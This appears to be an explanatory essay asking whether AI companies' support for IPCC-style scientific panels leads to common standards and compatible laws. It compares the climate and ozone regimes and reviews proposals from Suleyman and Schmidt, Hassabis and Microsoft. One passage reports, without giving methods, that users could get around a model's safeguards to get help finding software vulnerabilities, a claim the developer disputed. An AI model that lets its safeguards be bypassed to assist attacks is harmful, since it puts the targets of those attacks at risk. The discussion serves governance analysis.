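# Industry support for international scientific panels on AI, and whether common standards and compatible laws can follow

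## Assessing evidence, setting standards and making law

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Governments that want to regulate these models depend on the companies for much of their information about them. Since 2023, leaders of several of the companies have called for an international scientific-assessment body, a panel that would gather and weigh existing research for governments but make no rules. They usually propose basing it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two such efforts now exist for AI, the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel. In 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories proposed a US-led body that would also set standards.

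A panel's findings are not binding, so their effect depends on how others use them. If companies accept a common account of AI's capabilities and risks, will common standards and compatible laws follow?

Common standards and compatible laws may not follow automatically from a scientific panel. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the international governance of AI into eight functions and marks which goals each one serves. It treats building consensus on risks as helpful for safe development, but marks it "no" for harmonising regulation. Only setting standards and helping countries put them into practice get a "yes" for that goal. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so people inside the companies were drawing this distinction in the same year company leaders began asking for a panel.

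### One capability, three functions

An AI model that can find flaws in software can help both attackers, who can use a flaw to crash or take over a computer, and defenders, who can patch the flaw if they find it first. Governments therefore have a reason to care about this capability, but it is not obvious how they should respond.

An assessment panel reports how strong the evidence is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found "particularly strong evidence" that AI systems give meaningful help in discovering software flaws. Its examples include a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted. The report also says that the effect on the frequency of attacks remains unknown, partly because better detection could explain a rise in recorded attacks. Five months later, the *Preliminary Report* (2026)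 of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave newer figures from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known flaw in a real codebase. The best preview models succeeded on 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 22.6% a year earlier.

Neither expert group has or claims any power over companies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) notes that the safety report makes no specific policy recommendations, and UN News (2026) describes the UN panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

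To turn a measurement such as a score of 83.1% into a technical standard, which is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or report something, a committee would have to fix the test conditions. These include whether the model sees the program's source code, which tools it may use, how many attempts it gets and whether the testers first switch off its refusals. Each of these choices can change the score. The safety report warns that a benchmark overstates a model's ability if the test data leaked into its training, and understates it if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. It adds that results from tests with source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

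Much of this work falls to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a nongovernmental federation of 170 national standards bodies, and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

Somebody must also check that a product or organisation meets the standard. This check is called conformity assessment. The developer's own engineers could run the flaw-finding test and sign a declaration, or an outside laboratory or government institute could run it. One such institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already has agreements to test models from five companies before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

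Only a legislature, or an agency it has authorized, can decide who must take the test and what happens to a model with a worrying result. Lawmakers might require extra safeguards, limit the model's release to vetted defenders, or forbid its release.

The United States has already acted on this capability without first setting a standard. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals off its two most advanced models, three days after their release, and Anthropic disabled them worldwide. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the order followed a report that users could get around the safeguards of one of the models, Claude Fable 5, and have it help identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the claim. Because there was no common test for such safeguards, neither side could cite a result that the other had agreed in advance to accept. An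 executive order that President Trump signed the same month lets developers volunteer up to 30 days of access before release, but as Tanner and colleagues observe, it specifies no test for that period, and it gives the government's own standards agency only a consultative role.

### What a company gives up

A company gives up fairly little by supporting a panel. The panel needs information about unreleased or recent models, and *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) predicts that any such body will have to negotiate standing arrangements with companies to get it. A company that agrees loses some control over what outsiders know and may no longer be able to argue that the science is unsettled, but it still makes every decision about what to train and when to release it.

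Frontier developers (companies that train frontier models) can currently choose their own evaluations and describe the results in their own formats. A common standard would take away that choice and let readers compare each developer's results with its rivals'. In exchange, the developers' engineers would help write the standard. Committees need these engineers because they know the models best, but their involvement can also lead to regulatory capture, in which a rule-making body comes to serve the firms it is meant to oversee.

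A law can take the release decision away from a company and impose fines for a wrong answer. Supporting a panel commits a company to much less, so that support is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a binding rule.

Common rules can also benefit developers, however. A developer that sells in thirty countries would rather run one test for flaws than thirty, and Ho and colleagues argue that inconsistent national regulation could make developers unwilling to export to some countries. A company may therefore oppose regulation in general but still want any rules it faces to be uniform. Governments benefit too, since a country with strict rules has less to fear from a neighbour that applies the same ones.

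### How the rules of different regions can fit together

Harmonisation means making the rules of different jurisdictions the same or nearly the same. Regulatory interoperability is a weaker form of uniformity, in which the rules differ but a company can meet them with the same evidence and procedures.

Thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, show the difference between harmonising rules and making them interoperable. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, while President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required reports above 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have fallen under the European rule but not the American one. Harmonising the two would have meant choosing one number, whereas making them interoperable would have kept both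 and required only a common way of counting and one report that either authority would accept. Researchers disagree about whether the count should include the computation that developers spend on a model after its main training run (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

Legislatures can make their laws compatible in at least four ways. One is to enact identical text. This gives the closest match but is the most easily disrupted, because each legislature must then amend its law in step with the others, and courts may still interpret the same words differently. Another is to write different laws that refer to the same standard. For example, one country might require the flaw-finding test for every large developer and another only for suppliers of its power grid, and a developer covered by both laws would run the test once.

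Under a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction accepts tests or approvals made in another, even if the two use different tests. If a British institute examines a model, for example, a Japanese regulator accepts the result as its own. Above all, this requires Japan to trust the British institute. Governments can also sign a treaty promising to keep certain rules, which each then writes into national law and enforces against its own offenders.

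None of these routes needs a global regulator, because national or regional authorities carry out the inspections and impose the fines. The Carnegie Endowment calls the likely result a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the rest. Participating countries can use trade to put pressure on those that stay outside. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse AI imports from countries without international certification, much as they can close their airspace to flights from countries without aviation certification. The drawback of a regime complex is that no institution can resolve contradictions, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found its own.

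### What each link needs

Evidence can lead to a standard only if a panel describes a capability precisely enough to measure and the measurement is repeatable. AI testing often does not meet these conditions. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally regard evaluations as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can shift a score significantly. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

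The committee must also keep pace with advances in AI. CyberGym scores rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, so a committee that spent two years agreeing on a 50% threshold would have published it well after the leading models had passed it. Waiting for firmer evidence adds to the delay, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. Companies must also keep co-operating when a draft test makes their own model look bad, and a general statement of support for science does not commit them to that.

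A standard can lead to law only if legislators can act on the results it produces. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that reproduces most known flaws in public code may be of little help in attacking a bank whose code it cannot see. Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger and wants tests convincing enough to do it, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed an AI treaty, would make developers prove safety. Who bears the burden of proof is a political choice that no standards committee can settle, and two countries using the same test could choose differently.

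Governments also need people who can run or check the tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. That weakness is a problem for mutual recognition, which depends more on laboratories than on ministries.

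Compatible laws also require governments to choose the same standard, or at least to trust one another's test results. That is difficult for software flaws, because the details of a good test would interest any intelligence service. Agreement on the facts would not produce agreement on priorities either. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

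Standards can also be developed without a panel, and laws can be passed without a panel or standards. ISO and IEC had begun work on AI standards before the current assessments existed. A panel's report may have had no influence on a standard published after it, so crediting the panel would require evidence that its findings influenced the committee's work or the law.

### Proposals since 2018

The plan for an IPCC of AI predates the companies' public interest in one. In June 2018, just before a summit of the G7 group of advanced economies, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The Canadian Prime Minister's office published a mandate under which the panel would produce "reports and assessments, at the request of its members" and include industry alongside scientists and governments. The plan met early opposition from Eline Chivot, who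 argued in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"* that it would hinder cooperation between countries. Just over a year after the mandate came out, WIRED reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that the United States was the only G7 country still outside the panel.

The panel, by then renamed the Global Partnership on AI, launched in June 2020 with the United States among its founders. It never became the authority its sponsors had imagined. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this partly to the requirement that members endorse the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which limited who could join. In a joint declaration published by the Government of Canada, Canada and France still cite the partnership's launch alongside their work for the "alignment and convergence" of AI rules. Ho and colleagues, however, list it among the bodies that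 build consensus, not those that set standards. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work in a grouping of 44 countries (OECD, 2024).

Proposals for international AI bodies multiplied in 2023. In the spring three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful systems, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Others in the industry asked that year for a panel like the IPCC. In November governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created its panel of 40 experts. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same year, and 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it in July 2026. Assessment and standard-setting,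 two of the three functions, now have rival sponsors, because the laboratory heads' 2026 plan would put both in one body under American leadership.

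## Climate and ozone: how industry responded to shared science

In the late 1980s, governments set up expert panels on climate change and on the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The climate panel, the IPCC, is the model for most of the AI proposals. Industry fought early calls for regulation on both problems. Governments set the first international limits on the main ozone-depleting chemicals and agreed within three years to end production of them. They still have not agreed on a common binding limit on greenhouse gases, nearly four decades after the IPCC's founding.

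### How the IPCC works

The IPCC relies on published, peer-reviewed work rather than doing its own research, and it sets out options without prescribing a policy, as MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, explains. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau chooses authors from the nominees for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of limiting it. Each group writes a report, and a shorter synthesis follows.

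Any expert who registers can comment on the first draft of an IPCC report. The authors revise it and add a draft summary for policymakers, and experts and governments then comment on both. Governments can then comment in writing on the summary once more. Review editors check that the authors have considered every substantive point, and the authors must reply in writing to each comment on the first two drafts. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment Report, which came out between 2021 and 2023. The panel publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the finished report, so a critic can trace how a passage changed.

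IPCC authors settle disagreements by discussion rather than by vote. Where doubt remains, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, describes how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This allows authors who disagree about a forecast to sign a joint statement of how uncertain it is.

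Finally, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until all the participating governments agree, a step that IPCC rules call "approval". The authors attend to make sure that changes stay consistent with the underlying report. Governments accept that report as a whole without negotiating its wording, which the rules call "acceptance". A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later. Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair quoted in *Governmental Approval*, told governments that they had "full ownership" of a report because they had approved it.

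An IPCC assessment cycle now takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The first assessment took less than two years, from November 1988 to August 1990, and the sixth took almost seven and a half, based on the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the next reports.

Governments also control the IPCC's timetable, and since 2024 they have failed to agree on one for its seventh assessment. Dozens of countries want all three reports before the next global review of progress under the Paris Agreement ends in 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want a longer timetable, arguing that poorer countries need more time to contribute and review. Kari De Pryck of the University of Geneva told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but some concerns about inclusion were legitimate.

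The sixth attempt to agree, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, broke down and left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting called a "serious funding crisis". On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The United States had announced in January that it would leave the IPCC.

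### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade association, set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, within months of the IPCC's founding. Two years later the coalition had 79 members. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs its history from congressional testimony, tax records, internal files and interviews. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up nearly half of its membership on average, and the American Petroleum Institute represented the major oil companies. Governments had just imposed cuts on the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the coalition's members wanted to avoid similar cuts.

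The coalition told Congress that the science was too uncertain to justify action, that cuts would be expensive and that the United States should not act alone. But it did not oppose research or assessment in general. It monitored the IPCC's work and asked for industry scientists to take part in climate research. It also urged the Senate to approve the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which at American insistence contained no binding cuts.

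The coalition's argument about uncertainty became much harder to defend in December 1995, when the IPCC concluded in its second assessment that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". That month, the coalition's own scientists also told it in an internal memo that virtually all the contrarian scientists' arguments were false. The coalition nevertheless joined a campaign accusing Ben Santer, lead author of the key IPCC chapter, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, publicly explained the changes, and the parties to the convention endorsed the assessment in July 1996. BP left the coalition that October.

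The coalition lost the scientific argument but still got its way on policy, because it could argue about cost and fairness. It worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel on a measure opposing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 in July 1997. The coalition and several trade associations then launched a $13 million advertising campaign on the theme "It's not global and it won't work."

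That December, governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which required developed countries to cut emissions to 5% below 1990 levels by 2012 and exempted developing ones. President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in March 2001. Talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition that June included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." This may have been flattery. Brulle points to other influences, such as large corporations and conservative think-tanks, and a Senate vote of 95 to 0 suggests that many senators needed little persuading.

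The first treaty with binding cuts thus came nine years after the IPCC's founding, and it took effect only in 2005, without the United States. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country. The IPCC's fifth assessment helped inform its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and the agreement includes a procedure for reviewing progress towards that goal. But after 27 years of assessments, each country still set its own emissions target and faced no penalty for missing it.

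### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required producers to halve their CFC output by the end of the century.

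The treaty requires its members to review its controls at least every four years, and to convene expert panels before each review. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another studies the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. A third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, deals more directly with industrial practice than the IPCC does. It advises on which uses of a chemical can already switch to an alternative and at what cost. Its members include experts from companies that make or use the chemicals, as well as officials and academics. Stephen Andersen of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was its founding co-chair and also led its committee on solvents. Companies therefore have a say in judgments that affect their own sales, but regulators would struggle to learn from anyone else whether, for example, a factory can clean circuit boards without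 CFCs.

Governments soon tightened the treaty. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and argues that later developments transformed it. In London in June 1990, the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The United States later brought its deadline forward to the end of 1995, and developing countries had until 2010. Industrialised countries, which consumed more than 80% of CFCs, agreed to set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change, but refused to make companies license the new technology.

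The protocol's trade provisions also made it costly for countries not to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year after the treaty took effect, and the treaty provided for later bans on products containing CFCs. A country that refused to join would lose export markets, and a chemical company could gain little by moving its production there. Every UN member state has since joined.

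### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy. It opposed regulation for the next decade. Smith (1998) compares its conduct in the early 1980s to that of several oil companies in the 1990s.

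DuPont's executives later said that they had simply followed the science in deciding to stop making CFCs. In early March 1988, the chairman, Richard Heckert, still said that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, the company announced that it would end production. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, officials attributed the reversal to a new international study that had found ozone losses of up to 3% over some densely populated areas.

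Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that the important decision came in 1986 and was largely commercial. CFCs were no longer very profitable. The United States had restricted them in spray cans in the 1970s but European governments had not, so American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had spare capacity. For more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont stopped funding research on the alternatives it had identified in the early 1980s, because customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes. Buyers had less reason to resist than those prices suggest, since CFCs were only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

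In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which revived the political pressure. By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager, Joe Steed, believed that strict American controls were inevitable unless industry acted. A treaty would at least bind European competitors too, and DuPont wanted an assurance that its terms would give them no advantage. DuPont publicly supported international limits in September 1986. Dialogue Earth reports that the company applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after the treaty was signed.

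Science did contribute to the 1986 decision. Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mac McFarland used models similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report and found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They had good production figures because the industry had developed a reliable system for reporting its output. Senior management accepted their advice to cap production at existing levels. Companies find it harder to dismiss an international assessment when their own scientists have reached the same result.

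Accounts differ on how strong an agreement DuPont wanted. Smith says it lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a quick, binding agreement and then for a stronger one. Maxwell and Briscoe found that it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, when the EPA wanted ten, and that it preferred the treaty to tougher domestic law. Heckert's comments in March 1988 fit Maxwell and Briscoe's account better, at least until the company reversed its position that month.

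DuPont also could not control what followed. Instead of waiting for DuPont's substitutes, electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. Congress taxed windfall profits from CFCs and limited HCFCs, a group of replacements that DuPont had hoped would meet as much as 40% of future demand.

### Why ozone rules came faster

The first difference is the cost of complying. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product, and the cost of replacing them was spread thinly across the industries that used them. Maxwell and Briscoe expected the cost of limiting climate change to fall much more heavily on particular industries. Coal companies also had nothing like DuPont's CFC substitutes to sell, because a switch to nuclear or solar power would have benefited other companies.

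The CFC industry had fewer than half a dozen major producers, which stood to gain from regulation at the expense of smaller rivals that could not make the more complex substitutes. The Global Climate Coalition included dozens of companies and associations from mining, power generation, transport and other industries, many of which expected to lose from any binding limit. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries, so industry also feared foreign competition. The Montreal Protocol also set easier terms for developing countries, but its trade restrictions and fund gave them strong reasons to join and eventually phase out CFCs too.

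It is impossible to say how much each of these differences contributed, because there are only two cases and all the differences favoured ozone. But DuPont's history suggests that the threat of domestic regulation mattered a great deal. The company had known of possible substitutes for years and did little with them until it expected governments to act.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still debating whether chlorine or natural causes had produced the Antarctic ozone hole, so the common claim that they acted because of a scientific consensus does not fit the dates. Earlier in the decade, the US National Academy of Sciences had reduced its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16% in one report to between 2% and 4%. Strong evidence from aircraft measurements linking chlorine to the hole emerged only after the signing. The next step, from a 50% cut to a complete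 phase-out, did follow a firm scientific finding.

On climate, unlike ozone, scientific consensus came before binding rules. Governments endorsed the IPCC's finding of human influence in 1996, but the United States later rejected Kyoto. Consensus was therefore not necessary for the first ozone rules, and it was not enough to secure American participation in the first binding climate rules. Assessments may have had more effect on ozone policy because the ozone treaty already contained a production limit, which its members could tighten when the evidence changed. No comparable climate limit existed during the IPCC's first nine years.

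### Does consensus understate risk?

A procedure that needs everyone's agreement may produce findings that are too cautious. Quartz described governments bargaining over the IPCC's 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia resisted a statement that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change. China tried to remove from the text the finding that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds in 12 years, though it accepted the figures in a chart. *Politics of Approval* calls the approval session governments' last chance to "contain, control or elevate" the meaning of what the authors wrote.

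Scientists can also underestimate a risk even when governments play no part. The National Academy published its estimate of 2% to 4% only two or three years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. They had not expected the hole to form so quickly or to be so large.

The IPCC replies that authors attend the approval sessions and that delegates cannot rewrite the chapters behind the summary. Its vocabulary for uncertainty also lets authors report a severe but unlikely outcome without claiming that it will happen. Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of its Bureau, argue that approval creates shared ownership of the findings, which is key to the findings' influence.

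These safeguards make it hard for governments to insert false statements. They are less effective against omission, because a delegation can press to remove an inconvenient sentence without contradicting the chapters, and many policymakers will read only the summary. They do nothing to prevent delay, as the dispute over the seventh assessment shows.

### How AI compares

Writers on AI governance have mostly looked to the IPCC as a model. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) concluded that AI needs the scientific consensus-building that the IPCC provides, but it treated setting common standards as a separate function, modelled on other bodies such as the one for civil aviation. Bommasani argues that AI has reports that synthesise evidence but no established process for forming a consensus, and he wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to take on the task. He credits the IPCC with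 broad changes in international practice, which seems to overstate its influence given the Kyoto Protocol's limited success.

AI resembles both cases economically. Like fossil fuels, it has uses throughout the economy, so strict limits could be expensive for many industries besides the one that makes it. As with CFCs, a small number of companies produce the most advanced versions. But a frontier developer lacks a more profitable substitute to sell if governments restrict its current product. The closest parallel to DuPont would be a developer that already pays for extensive safety testing and would gain if a law made its rivals do the same. That advantage is probably much smaller than the one DuPont expected, and the developer could lose it if competitors in other countries escaped the law.

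AI's risks are also harder to measure than either environmental problem. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, whereas the harm from an AI model depends on who uses it, with which tools and behind which safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare frontier AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. They argue that this is not possible for general-purpose AI and report no consensus on how best to model its risks. Developers who follow the code of practice under the EU's AI Act are expected to use "state of the art" methods, which the code does not define. An AI panel might therefore agree that a danger is serious but have no measure, like tonnes of CFCs, on which governments could set a limit.

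AI companies also started from a different position. DuPont and the members of the Global Climate Coalition were responding to scientific findings that threatened established products, whereas the leaders of several AI companies asked for an international panel before one existed.

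## The company proposals of 2023 and 2024 for an IPCC-style panel

Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in the Financial Times on 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), they argued that calls to "just regulate" were as simplistic as calls to press on, because politicians did not yet know what they would be regulating.

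On 27 October the Carnegie Endowment published a summary of the design, the *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had joined as an author, as had Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and three others from outside the AI companies.

### What the panel would do

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to tell governments which models exist, what they can do, what their technical specifications and risks are, and who is deploying them and where. It would also report what the latest research suggests about the future and where the models might be in three years. The panel would publish regular assessments, with estimated dates for technical milestones, and keep track of possible solutions.

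The Carnegie summary set out seven design principles:

- The panel would include experts from around the world, so that governments and companies everywhere could trust its work.
- Scientists would lead it, drawing on knowledge from companies, universities, governments and civil society, and would keep commercial bias out of the analysis.
- It would deal only with safety and security and leave other AI questions to other forums.
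- It would protect companies' intellectual property, so that all the major developers would feel comfortable giving it detailed information.
- It would avoid acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority.
- It would develop internationally recognised benchmarks for tracking progress in AI.
- It would have stable funding, so that no funder could influence its conclusions.

Suleyman and Schmidt ruled out primary research and policy proposals because a more active role would create conflicts of interest. They expected such a narrow panel to be "cheap to run". The later summary left slightly more room for the panel's role to expand, describing it as purely fact-finding "initially" and expressing hope that success would lead to further cooperation.

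The principle on benchmarks fits awkwardly with the ban on research, because producing a benchmark involves writing test tasks and running models on them. Suleyman and colleagues expected government safety institutes to do research directly, so the panel might only have chosen among the institutes' tests. Even that would have brought it close to setting standards, because a test that every government and company uses is part of a common standard. The IPCC provides a precedent, since it also writes the methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions.

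### Getting data from companies

The panel would have had no power to demand information, so if a company withheld something, the panel would have relied on public information. Suleyman and Schmidt thought companies would share more if they had a trusted body to report to, and that they could start doing so before any law required it.

Protecting trade secrets would have made the panel quite different from the IPCC. Outsiders can check how the IPCC reached a finding, but they could not check a finding based on a company's confidential tests. Suppose Anthropic told the panel that an unreleased model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The proposal left open whether the panel could tell governments, and whether a panel member who worked for a rival developer could see the information.

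A panel limited to published work would have had much less to assess. Three months earlier, Ho and colleagues had noted that a recent IPCC report drew on 14,000 papers, but that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. They suggested that a panel might have to encourage research itself by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. They also doubted that a panel that sought broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively, and thought that less formal advisory groups might keep up with AI better.

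Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists to run the panel instead of diplomats or political appointees, and neither proposal gives governments a vote on the findings. Without that vote, the panel would have avoided the IPCC's line-by-line bargaining, but it would also have lacked the commitment that governments make when they approve a report's text.

### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in an interview with the Guardian the same month. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he saw an equivalent of the IPCC as only the first step. He also wanted an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to oversee AI safety research, and eventually an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

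Hassabis wanted a panel because he worried that governments would respond to AI too slowly, whereas Suleyman and Schmidt worried that governments would regulate it before they understood it. He said that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and could not risk a similar delay with AI. But the IPCC had existed for most of that delay, so his example gives little reason to expect that an AI panel would make governments act faster.

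By the following spring, Google DeepMind's position was more specific. Lue (2024), in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, wrote that if the report commissioned at Bletchley succeeded, it should become more permanent, loosely on the IPCC model. He hoped governments at the Seoul summit would also agree a roadmap for standardising tests of frontier models, and wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of national testing regimes. Under this plan, the panel would inform governments, which would then have to organise the work on standards.

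### Microsoft's scheme

Microsoft put forward the most elaborate company plan of the period. In October 2023 it invited experts on aviation, nuclear, climate, financial and research institutions to a workshop at its headquarters. It published their case studies in 2024, along with its own conclusions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote the foreword. They had come to think that choosing an institution to copy mattered less than working out which functions of such institutions AI needed.

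Under the scheme, companies develop industry standards based on what works in practice, with help from researchers and civil society. National governments then base their regulation on those standards. International agreements also build on them, and deal with matters that no country can handle alone.

Microsoft wanted the international layer to control the gravest risks, such as AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons, to make regulations interoperable, and to achieve "inclusive progress", meaning that people around the world could help develop AI and benefit from it. Four functions would support these three outcomes.

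| Function | Models | Outcomes it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and managing global safety and security risks | International Atomic Energy Agency, Financial Stability Board | Control of grave risks |
| Setting common standards and codes of conduct and applying them consistently | Bodies for civil aviation, nuclear power, banking and money laundering | All three, but mainly control of grave risks and interoperability |
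| Building scientific consensus on risks and safety practices | IPCC | All three |
| Widening access to computing power, models and skills | CERN, International Atomic Energy Agency | Inclusive progress and interoperability |

For the gravest risks, Microsoft proposed that a network of government safety institutes write common tests and safety standards. A developer would notify its home government before training a highly capable model. The cloud companies that rent out computing power would check that the developer had done so, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. Governments would share this information with one another. Later they could require developers to pass safety tests, and allow only licensed cloud companies to host the most capable models.

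### From consensus to compatible rules

Microsoft calls scientific consensus a "key enabler" of all three outcomes, but explains why in only a few sentences. It argues that if experts agree on how to measure AI's capabilities and risks, companies will apply safety practices more consistently and governments will interpret the most serious risks more similarly. Shared knowledge would also give the people who write standards better information and make it easier for them to reach agreement.

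The scheme is most convincing on grave risks, because there is somebody to carry out each step. The safety institutes would use scientific reports to develop shared tests, governments would require their own developers to pass them, and other governments could recognise the results.

Microsoft points out that the American and European thresholds for training compute had already diverged, and concludes that governments need more research consensus. Research could show how closely computing power tracks dangerous capabilities, but to set a threshold, legislators would still have to decide how many harmless models developers should have to report in order to catch one dangerous model.

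Microsoft also gives legislatures little reason to adopt the institutes' tests. It notes that a country that fails to meet aviation standards can lose access to other countries' markets, and that the body that fights money laundering uses peer review backed by commercial and reputational consequences. But it proposes no comparable penalty for a country that ignores the AI standards. A developer based in such a country could notify a participating government, but would not have to.

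For less severe risks, Microsoft proposes to reach interoperability by starting with shared principles and codes of conduct, then moving on to technical standards and common document templates. Governments and companies would revise these as they gained experience. The sequence includes no scientific panel and no step from science to law, though Microsoft admits that the science of testing AI is unsettled and expects the codes to need refining as it improves.

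Some of the difficulty comes from two meanings of "consensus". Microsoft writes that national regulation should build on "consensus-based standards", meaning standards whose text the members of a committee have agreed on. A scientific panel's consensus is an agreement about what the evidence shows. Companies can adopt the same standard to make trade easier while disagreeing about the risk it addresses, and governments that agree about a risk can still support rival standards.

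Ho and colleagues had marked consensus-building as not helping to harmonise regulation, which seems to contradict Microsoft. Both views can be right if Microsoft means only that consensus makes standards easier to write, and that the standards then make the rules compatible. But in that case a panel would do little to make rules compatible unless another body turned its findings into standards and governments chose to use them.

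### What the companies said and how they lobbied

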